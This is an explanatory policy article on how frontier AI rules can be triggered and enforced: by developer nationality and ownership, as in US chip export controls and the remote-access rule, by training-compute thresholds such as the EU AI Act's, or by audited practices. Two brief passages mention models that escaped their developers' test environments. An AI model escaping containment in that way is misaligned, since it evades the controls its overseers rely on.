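# Regulating frontier AI by developer nationality, by compute and firm size, or by audited internal practices

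## What a frontier AI rule has to decide

Frontier AI regulation is the part of technology law that covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, was among the first measures to single out such models. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, and legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have since passed bills. Governments have also used export controls, an older tool, for the same purpose.

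A general-purpose model can do many things, such as write text, produce computer code and analyse images, while a narrow model does one job, such as ranking search results. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, but the term is harder to define in a statute. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops on the subject in 2023, point out that people use it in two senses. In one sense, the frontier is the cutting edge, which moves as the field advances. In the other, a frontier model is any model above some level of danger, whenever it was released. As newer models overtake it, a model can stop being a frontier model in the first sense but remain one in the second.

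*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving definition, under which a model or system counts as frontier if it trails the best available by at most twelve months on a wide range of general tests. Lawmakers have mostly used other terms, such as "dual-use foundation models" in the 2023 US executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that these terms are not synonymous, so a developer can be at the frontier in one jurisdiction but not in another.

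The rules target three severe risks. The first is that a model helps someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule this out. The second is cyberattack. The US company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Nothing on that scale has happened, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites recent incidents in which models escaped their developers' test environments. The companies were using these models internally, so a rule that applies only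 once a model goes on sale would come too late for those models.

### The technical terms

A model consists largely of weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer arrives at by training, which means running data through the model and adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Several US laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which would take one such chip roughly ten thousand years to reach, or ten thousand of them about a year.

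FLOP counts total operations, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second is a rate, like speed. Even good policy papers mix up the two. The 10^26 threshold is a total, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, both describe it as operations per second.

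Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. It also takes compute, and many recent models give better answers when they use more of it to work through intermediate steps, so training compute alone no longer determines what a model can do.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can then run or modify it, the developer cannot recall it, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. It cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs an existing stronger model, but it lets a developer come close to that model's abilities cheaply. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from leading models.

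### Trigger, obligation, verification

Every rule on frontier AI contains three decisions, which debate tends to treat as one. Suppose a statute requires any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to write a plan for guarding against severe misuse, follow it, and let an outside auditor check its compliance each year. The compute threshold is the trigger, which determines whom the rule covers. Writing and following the plan is the obligation, and the yearly audit is the verification method.

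Each part can change independently. A rule could use annual revenue as the trigger and keep the same plan and auditor, or it could keep the compute trigger and require only that the developer notify the government. A state inspector or the chief executive's signature could replace the auditor. Real bills also mix the parts. For example, CSIS describes a Michigan bill that uses a developer's spending on compute as the trigger and requires evaluation by an outside party.

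Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same distinction between what triggers a rule and what the rule then requires. They describe a possible statute in which one sufficiently large model brings the whole company under supervision, including matters that have little to do with that model, such as how the company watches for sabotage by its own staff. They also show that obligations can range from publishing some facts about a developer's riskiest activities to being regulated like the operator of a nuclear power plant, with licences for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for personnel. So a critic of "compute-based regulation" may be objecting to the use of compute to choose whom to cover, or to the obligations placed on covered developers, and the second objection would still apply if the trigger changed.

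Someone has to verify both that a developer meets a rule's trigger and that it has done what the rule requires. The first check is easy to forget. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier New York AI measure that left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies disclosed nothing and outsiders could not tell whether a silent company was breaking the rule or was not covered by it.

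### Who owns the developer, and how large it is

An identity-based rule applies because of a party's nationality, headquarters or ownership. That party may be the developer, its customer or the individual user. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic is an American developer, and the directive applied to it because of its users' citizenship.

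An entity-based rule has a trigger of size, such as revenue or research spending, and applies whatever flag the firm flies. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer as an illustration a threshold of $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development. A small laboratory with a foreign parent could fall under an identity-based rule and escape an entity-based one, while a domestic company with an enormous research budget would be in the opposite position. (Ball and Ramakrishnan use "entity-based" more broadly, for rules whose duties reach the whole firm as well, but it is the trigger that separates the two kinds.)

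Practice-based rules are named for what they require. They set obligations for how a developer tests, secures and governs its work, and use inspection or audit to check compliance. A legislature that adopts them still has to decide which developers they cover, and it may do so by compute, revenue or country. Nationality, size and audited practices are therefore partly answers to different questions, namely whom to regulate and what to require. But governments do sometimes use one in place of another, for example by excluding a foreign developer outright when they might have admitted it on condition of inspection.

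### Why triggers are proxies

US consumer law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can test a toy directly for the lead that does the harm. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model, because specialists disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Even a good test of dangerous abilities would come late, which Bommasani and colleagues call the problem of determination time. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can evaluate the model only once it exists and learn its effects on society only after release. A duty to take care during training therefore cannot very well depend on evaluation results or social effects.

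Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a trigger based directly on danger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. That incentive would be harmful, because governments currently learn much of what they know about these risks from developers' own testing.

So lawmakers commonly use a proxy, a fact that is easier to observe and tends to go along with the risk. The Federal Reserve, for example, gives closer scrutiny to US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, though a bank that size may be prudently run and a smaller one reckless. Proxies also help companies, because a plain number tells them in advance whether a rule will apply. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on similarly limited grounds. They regard training compute as a crude proxy for risk and would use it as an initial filter to pick out models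 for closer examination, with the choice of safeguards depending on what the examination finds.

Any proxy makes two kinds of error. It covers some cases that do not pose the risk (over-inclusion) and misses some that do (under-inclusion). A single trigger can do both. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a threshold based on number of employees, a common measure of firm size in other fields, would cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI, and might miss the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or even OpenAI and Anthropic, which can look rather small by head count. Proxies are also likely to miss narrow models. A system trained on specialised biological data might be dangerous in that field but do badly on the general tests that usually define the frontier.

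Moving a threshold up or down trades one error for the other. Toner and Fist describe two ways to ease this tradeoff. A legislature can set a narrow trigger and add criteria that bring in particular models, or it can set a broad trigger and let companies earn an exemption by showing responsible conduct, as US copyright law does for websites that take down infringing material on request. Both approaches require case-by-case decisions, so a regulator needs staff who can make them.

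How much of each error to accept is a judgement about how much harm each does. Over-inclusion burdens harmless firms and takes up the time of regulators, who have few technical experts. Under-inclusion leaves a dangerous developer unexamined. People who think catastrophe is likely will accept far more needless audits to avoid one missed case than people who think it remote. Better drafting won't resolve this disagreement about the risk.

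### Evasion, cost of checking, and age

Proxies fail in practice as well as in principle. Three practical tests apply to every trigger and obligation: how easily a developer can evade it, how much it costs to verify, and how soon it goes out of date.

Evasion means escaping a rule without reducing the risk it addresses. Toner and Fist give an example from finance. US institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people and businesses have responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. A developer might likewise divide its spending among several companies, or find a creative way of counting compute. Heim and Koessler note that a developer who really does train with less compute will, for a given method, generally get a weaker model. If that makes the model less dangerous, the rule has worked as intended. How easily a threshold can be evaded therefore depends on whether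 there is another way to get the same abilities. A company can also evade obligations by producing all the required documents without changing how it works.

Verification takes money, skilled people and access to secrets. Some facts are on public record, but an outsider may be able to confirm others, such as training compute, only with help from whoever runs the data centre. An auditor checking internal practices may need to read governance records, interview staff and examine unreleased models, which developers have legitimate reasons to guard. Easier measures are often less accurate. Heim and Koessler accept that direct estimates of risk and tests of a model's abilities track danger better than compute does, but they still prefer compute as the first filter because it is much easier to measure.

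Rules go out of date when the link between proxy and risk weakens. Early compute thresholds were based on pre-training, the first stage of training and at the time by far the largest, but later gains came increasingly from other stages and from inference. Legislators can plan for this by making rules easy to update. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that the European Commission may amend the EU's thresholds itself, whereas California's law requires only an annual reassessment. Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to replace the metric itself, not just adjust the number. Audit conclusions go out of date even faster. According to Brundage and colleagues, a conclusion that was accurate when issued can mislead within days or weeks because the developer has changed the model, the software around it or the way people use it.

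## Rules based on nationality and ownership

The most developed identity-based rules for AI are the US export controls on the chips that train and run large models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these controls, has tightened them in stages since October 2022, chiefly to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain. To comply, exporters have to know which companies count as Chinese. That is often unclear, because a company can buy through a foreign subsidiary, move its head office or rent chips.

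### How the law decides whose company it is

The simplest test is where a company has its headquarters. This is easy to check, since business registers usually give an address, but a group that fails the test at home can pass it by opening a subsidiary abroad.

US chip export rules also consider a buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo. It covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson,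 2026).

Governments also list specific foreign parties by name. The Entity List, which BIS maintains, covers companies, institutes and people that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Anyone can search it quickly, but a listed company can get around it by setting up a new firm that is not on the list.

A percentage test partly addresses that problem by extending the restrictions to firms that listed companies own. The 2025 Affiliates Rule from BIS sets the cut-off at 50 percent, counts indirect ownership, and adds together the stakes of several listed owners. The US Treasury has long applied a similar test to financial sanctions.

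The tests can give very different results. Suppose Alder and Birch are unrelated Chinese companies, both on the Entity List. An American exporter has orders for servers from three data-centre operators, all headquartered in Malaysia and none on any list.

| Who owns the Malaysian operator | Headquarters | Ultimate parent | Named list | 50 percent test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of the operator | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered |
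| Alder owns 30%, Birch owns 30%, Malaysian investors own the rest | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Covered |
| Alder owns 49%, a Malaysian family owns 51% | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Missed |

If Alder owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the operator, Alder's economic share of the operator is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The operator is still restricted because the 50 percent test applies to each layer separately. Alder's 60 percent stake makes the holding company a restricted owner, and the holding company's 60 percent stake then brings the operator under the restrictions. If Alder and Birch each hold 30 percent, the test counts their combined 60 percent, whether or not they act together.

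The 49 percent stake is one point below the 50 percent threshold, although a shareholder of that size may appoint directors and bring in most of the business. The 2025 rule treats a large minority stake as a warning sign that the exporter ought to investigate, so the decision is left to the exporter. Applying the test at each layer of ownership also gives some odd results. If Alder owned 50 percent of a holding company that owned 50 percent of an operator, the test would cover that operator even though Alder's economic share was only 25 percent, but it would not cover the operator in which Alder holds 49 percent directly.

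The ultimate-parent test depends on the parent's country, so it would cover the two-layer operator even if Alder were on no list. It works less well when ownership is split, because BIS guidance sets no percentage for "ultimate parent". Neither Alder nor Birch looks like a parent at 30 percent, so an exporter would have to judge who controls the operator. If Alder were a listed company from a country outside D:5, the parent test would miss all three operators, while the 50 percent test would still cover two. Verification also gets harder with each layer. The exporter in this example needs the shareholder registers of both the operator and the Singapore holding company, and private holding companies in many places do not publish theirs.

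The 50 percent test is not currently in force. BIS published the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025, then suspended it for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. Until then, exporters of advanced chips must still apply the headquarters and parent tests, but Entity List restrictions on other goods do not automatically extend to a listed company's separate subsidiaries.

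### The AI Diffusion Rule

The parent test was in doubt for a year because of a rule that was never enforced. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had applied to particular destinations and buyers, but this one would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. It also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

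The exceptions varied by country, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Eighteen allies and partners could receive advanced chips without a licence, and other countries not under an arms embargo could receive limited amounts of computing power. Data-centre companies from the United States and some allied countries could also apply for a single authorisation to build abroad.

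Industry and several US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS had introduced the parent requirement in November 2023, but for the most powerful chips the Diffusion Rule had moved it into the section of the regulations that held the new worldwide licence. Once BIS stopped enforcing that section, exporters could reasonably wonder whether they still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore. BIS settled the question only on May 31, 2026, when it stated in guidance that the requirement had applied all along.

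Five days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials worried Chinese firms had already used overseas subsidiaries to acquire Blackwells, a recent generation of Nvidia chips they could not buy at home. The guidance did little about chips already in place, and BIS told bona fide data-centre operators they could keep using and servicing theirs until further notice.

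The Diffusion Rule formally ended in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, but kept an exception for companies that manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of the controls on chips made abroad with US technology.

### Rented chips and Megaspeed

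US export controls did not stop data centres in third countries from renting out chips that could not be shipped to the customer without a licence. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion. BIS concluded then that providing computing capacity over a network was outside the export regulations, and it confirmed this view in 2014. On that reading, nothing is exported when a customer in Shanghai logs in to a machine in Malaysia, because the chips stay where they are.

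Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, is the best-known case, and it involves two activities, one of which is renting out computing power. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed as a provider of computing power to Chinese companies, using chips in Southeast Asian data centres, some in Malaysia. Under the 2009 opinion, Megaspeed could do this, although BIS made claims in the November 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

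US authorities also suspect, but have not established, that the chips themselves were diverted to China. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company's sites together with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal. Singapore's government has confirmed that it is investigating possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and of suspicions that some of the chips went on to China. As of mid-November 2026, neither government had announced a finding.

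Estimates of the wider trade are also uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Some of the evidence is public, including customs data in which China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries. The customs category includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell, but the article argues that many are AI servers because shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far above the price of an ordinary server. That is good evidence of a substantial trade in AI servers, but the 1.5 gigawatt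 figure rests partly on the firm's private data.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the rental gap on November 19, 2026. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it presents the new rule as a logical extension of the old ones, arguing that companies that need a licence to receive advanced chips should not be able to use large numbers of them remotely without one.

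The operator must first identify the customer. The rule applies if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. It therefore covers a Singapore firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

The rule covers a data centre that provides such customers with computing power with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, 2,400 of the older A100s, or 330 B200s, which are Blackwell chips.

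TPP measures processing speed, so the threshold also limits how quickly a customer can complete a training run. At 16-bit precision, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer just below it would need more than four years at full speed to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in US state laws, but could perform 10^25 operations in about five months. Such a customer could also run existing models for a large number of users. The rule therefore limits the largest training runs much more than smaller ones.

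An operator might respond by spreading a customer over several sites, so BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Norwegian operator gave its customer 400 H200s at each of two linked sites, the total would be about 12.7 million and the operator would need a licence. Without the link, each site would be counted separately, at 6.3 million. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to D:5 customers from the rest, which is legal and reduces how much of their business the rule covers. Splitting a customer's chips across sites makes it much harder to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it does little to hinder running a finished one.

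The licence requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips with "knowledge" that they will serve such customers. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS also requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This duty covers more than the conditions that trigger the licence requirement. In the example of the three Malaysian operators, a data centre that took the third one as a customer would have to find out about Alder's 49 percent stake and then decide whether Alder was in effect the parent.

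The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If the Norwegian operator bought its H200s for local customers and two years later rented 800 of them to the Singapore firm, it would need a licence then, even if somebody else had imported the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. BIS decides applications case by case, so a Chinese parent company does not automatically mean refusal. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers or social media users. That exemption may be hard to check, because the same chips can train a recommender or a language model, and the operator would have to know what its customer was running.

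BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter reports the transaction, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries. The requirement partly addresses relocation. A Chinese group that moved its head office and top holding company to Singapore might pass the headquarters and parent tests, but an exporter would still need a licence to ship chips to it there. However, even a Brazilian bank with no foreign owners needs its supplier to get a licence. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US control system.

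### The first weeks

The November rule reached well beyond the customers it targets. It made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries, or with parent companies there, to show a factory that an advanced chip is not meant for an AI data centre. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, writes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC responded by holding back deliveries to Chinese designers, including chips for phones, televisions and cars made with production methods about a decade old. The pause may end as designers submit their evidence, but in the meantime it is a clear case of over-inclusion, since a television chip cannot train a frontier model.

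The rule also seems to have pushed chips onto the second-hand market. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that the seller GPU Mart claims the rule caused a surge in sales of the B300, another Blackwell chip, and that a Shenzhen vendor says his customers include Russians and Iranians. Sellers have an interest in advertising a glut, but Nanos and colleagues also mention reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have put loans for such projects on hold. If nobody checks the buyers, closing the rental market will have moved some chips from data centres that inspectors could visit to unknown locations.

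Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Export controls apply when something leaves the country or changes hands outside it, so they are poorly suited to chips that never leave. According to ABC News, the House has passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access, and a Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track where AI chips are. Tracking would check a chip's location without relying on what buyers say about who owns their companies.

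Politics affects how firmly the government applies these rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS issued it. The Affiliates Rule is suspended during trade talks, so companies have to follow diplomacy as well as the regulations when they plan, even though better relations with China don't reduce the danger from a chip in the wrong hands.

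### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The rules discussed so far apply to companies. A June 2026 order applied a nationality test to individuals, barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order after tests of a new safeguard.

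Export law applies nationality tests in laboratories and factories. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so a company with controlled designs may need a licence before it lets a foreign engineer work on them. The company can comply because it knows who its engineers are and has seen their identity documents. Software on the internet had mostly been exempt. According to Wiley Rein's alert, BIS had historically held that no export took place when a foreign user worked with commercial software on a US server, as long as the user could not download the software and received no code or controlled technology. The June order applied to people who used a model in this way.

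A developer that sells access online knows little about its customers' nationality. An internet address suggests where someone is, but a French citizen may live in Boston. A payment card shows only the country of the bank that issued it. Only an identity document would prove citizenship, and roughly half of Americans have no valid passport. Many people also reach a model through an employer or another company's product, so the developer may see one business account with thousands of people behind it. It would then have to rely on each business customer to check its own users' citizenship. Even careful checks would not stop a citizen from sharing an account.

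The customer in the remote-access rule is much larger. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, 760 H200s cost about $20 million a year. An operator with a customer of that size can reasonably ask for share registers and pay a lawyer to read them. A developer cannot afford such checks on a person who pays $20 a month or nothing. Nationality is therefore a workable trigger for a small number of large customers, but not for a mass-market service unless the developer has already collected identity documents. If it hasn't and an order arrives without warning, the only sure way to keep out foreign nationals is to keep out everyone, which makes the order a temporary ban on the product.

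The government lifted the order after a safeguard changed, though the users' citizenship was the same as before. This suggests that the government was concerned about what a person could get the models to do, and that citizenship was a stand-in for that danger. It was a weak stand-in, because an American who wants help with a cyberattack is as dangerous as a foreigner with the same aim, and most foreign users want no such help. The order was both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and in practice it burdened all users.

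### When ownership is the risk itself

For some dangers, a developer's nationality matters in itself. Auditors infer how a company will behave from how it has behaved, and that inference fails if a government can order the company to change its behaviour and keep the order secret. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A developer there could have excellent security, honest managers and a spotless audit, and still have to hand over its customers' data or alter its product if an official asked. US action against Huawei, Kaspersky and TikTok rested largely on this kind of reasoning.

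The argument for restricting chips is different and in one respect simpler, because it does not depend on the company being under secret orders. BIS is concerned that the computing power could train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation by hostile states. If a state can commandeer a model that its own companies have trained, keeping computing power from those companies addresses the danger directly. Better testing or a more thorough safety plan at the company would not reduce that danger.

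This justifies an ownership test only to the extent that ownership matches the state's power to compel. A government can put pressure on people and property within its reach, which may be in a different place from the shareholders. A developer with a holding company in Singapore, no Chinese owners above 10 percent and all its engineers in Shenzhen would pass every test in this section, yet Chinese officials could easily put pressure on it. A firm with a Chinese parent but with its staff, servers and passwords all in Norway would be harder to coerce, though the parent could still replace its directors. A rule designed purely around compulsion would depend on where the key employees and their families live, who can change the software and who holds the encryption keys. The headquarters test remains in use partly because an address is much easier to check than those facts.

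Other governments can apply the same argument to American companies. The June order showed that Washington could interrupt a US developer's service to foreigners with little notice, and in this case the interruption affected everyone. A German hospital that depends on an American model has some reason to treat the developer's nationality as a risk, even if the developer is well run.

The argument from compulsion also doesn't help a country decide how to regulate its own developers. The models that escaped their test environments in 2026 belonged to American companies working under American law, with no hostile government involved. An identity-based rule aimed at foreign adversaries would not have covered any of those companies.

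## Training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies regardless of who owns the developer, so an American company and a Chinese one that train identical models in the same way are treated the same. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and several US states use 10^26. Developers have to estimate their total, either from the model's design or from the chips that trained it.

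### Two ways to count

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model first predicts each token (the forward pass), and the software then works out how to adjust every parameter, or weight, to improve the prediction (the backward pass). For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a dense transformer, a common type of language model in which every parameter works on every token, this gives:

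training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked this formula in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fuller calculation that includes the extra computation that long texts require gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 percent more.

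Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model that has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token needs about a tenth of the compute of a dense model of the same size trained on the same text.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

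Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent.

Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second (roughly an Nvidia H100), and gets 40 percent utilisation. The chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 1.04 × 10^24 a day. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the tenth day. After 90 days it has used 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it passes 10^26 on day 97. Training a dense model with a trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens would take about as much compute as the 90-day run.

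Near a threshold, small differences in the inputs determine whether a developer crosses it. At 50 percent utilisation, the same 90 days would give 1.17 × 10^26. The number format matters too, because chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so if the developer switched to 8-bit training at its original utilisation, it would pass 10^26 in about 48 days. The chip-performance measure in US export rules instead multiplies by the bit length of the numbers.

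Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission instead lets the developer choose a method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was just over 10^25.

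### The EU presumption

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classes such a model as a systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that puts it on the EU market, then has extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

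A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. Companies allocate their chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before training starts. The developer with 30,000 chips would therefore have to notify the Commission once it had planned its run, even though the run reaches the threshold only on day ten. It would have to report its estimate to two significant digits and explain how it calculated the number.

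The provider may use the notification to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, despite its training compute. The provider bears the burden of proof and can offer benchmark results, forecasts of the model's performance, or details of its size and data. The Commission will weigh this evidence against the compute figure, including how far it exceeds the threshold. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model harmless, because it regards safeguards as part of managing a risk that still exists. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the argument, the duties lapse, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

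The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can amend the threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the AI Act. As of July 27, 2026, the threshold in the official text was still 10^25.

The Commission will normally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

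A third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it, enough to trigger the presumption for a new model, without becoming the modified model's provider. The rule may also miss the kind of change that has recently mattered most. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that taught it to reason at length, a quarter of what went into the earlier stage. An outside company doing the same work on DeepSeek's published base model would have stayed under the one-third threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications now meet its test and describes the test as forward-looking.

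The United States had a national compute threshold for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also had a trigger for data centres with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, and the Commerce Department was supposed to replace both numbers with better ones (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day in office. The 30,000 chips in the example peak at 3 × 10^19 operations per second, so the data centre would never have been reportable, but the model would have been after 97 days.

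### What counts as training

According to the AI Act's preamble, the total covers computation meant to improve a model's abilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (producing training material with another model) and fine-tuning. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers can reasonably disagree about whether to count much of the computation related to these examples. They add that US states with near-identical thresholds might also decide this differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another. The Commission's guidelines and the study by Erben and colleagues already differ on what to count.

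| Use of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public, and includes discarded samples | Does not count if other developers could reuse the data |
| Abandoned experiments | Do not count | Do not count |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count, though running it to teach this particular model does |
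| Training models that are later merged | Counts for every model in the merger | Counts, with any shared base model counted once |

Erben and colleagues argue that reusable synthetic text resembles text by human authors, and that an auditor looking at a dataset can hardly tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble points toward the opposite conclusion.

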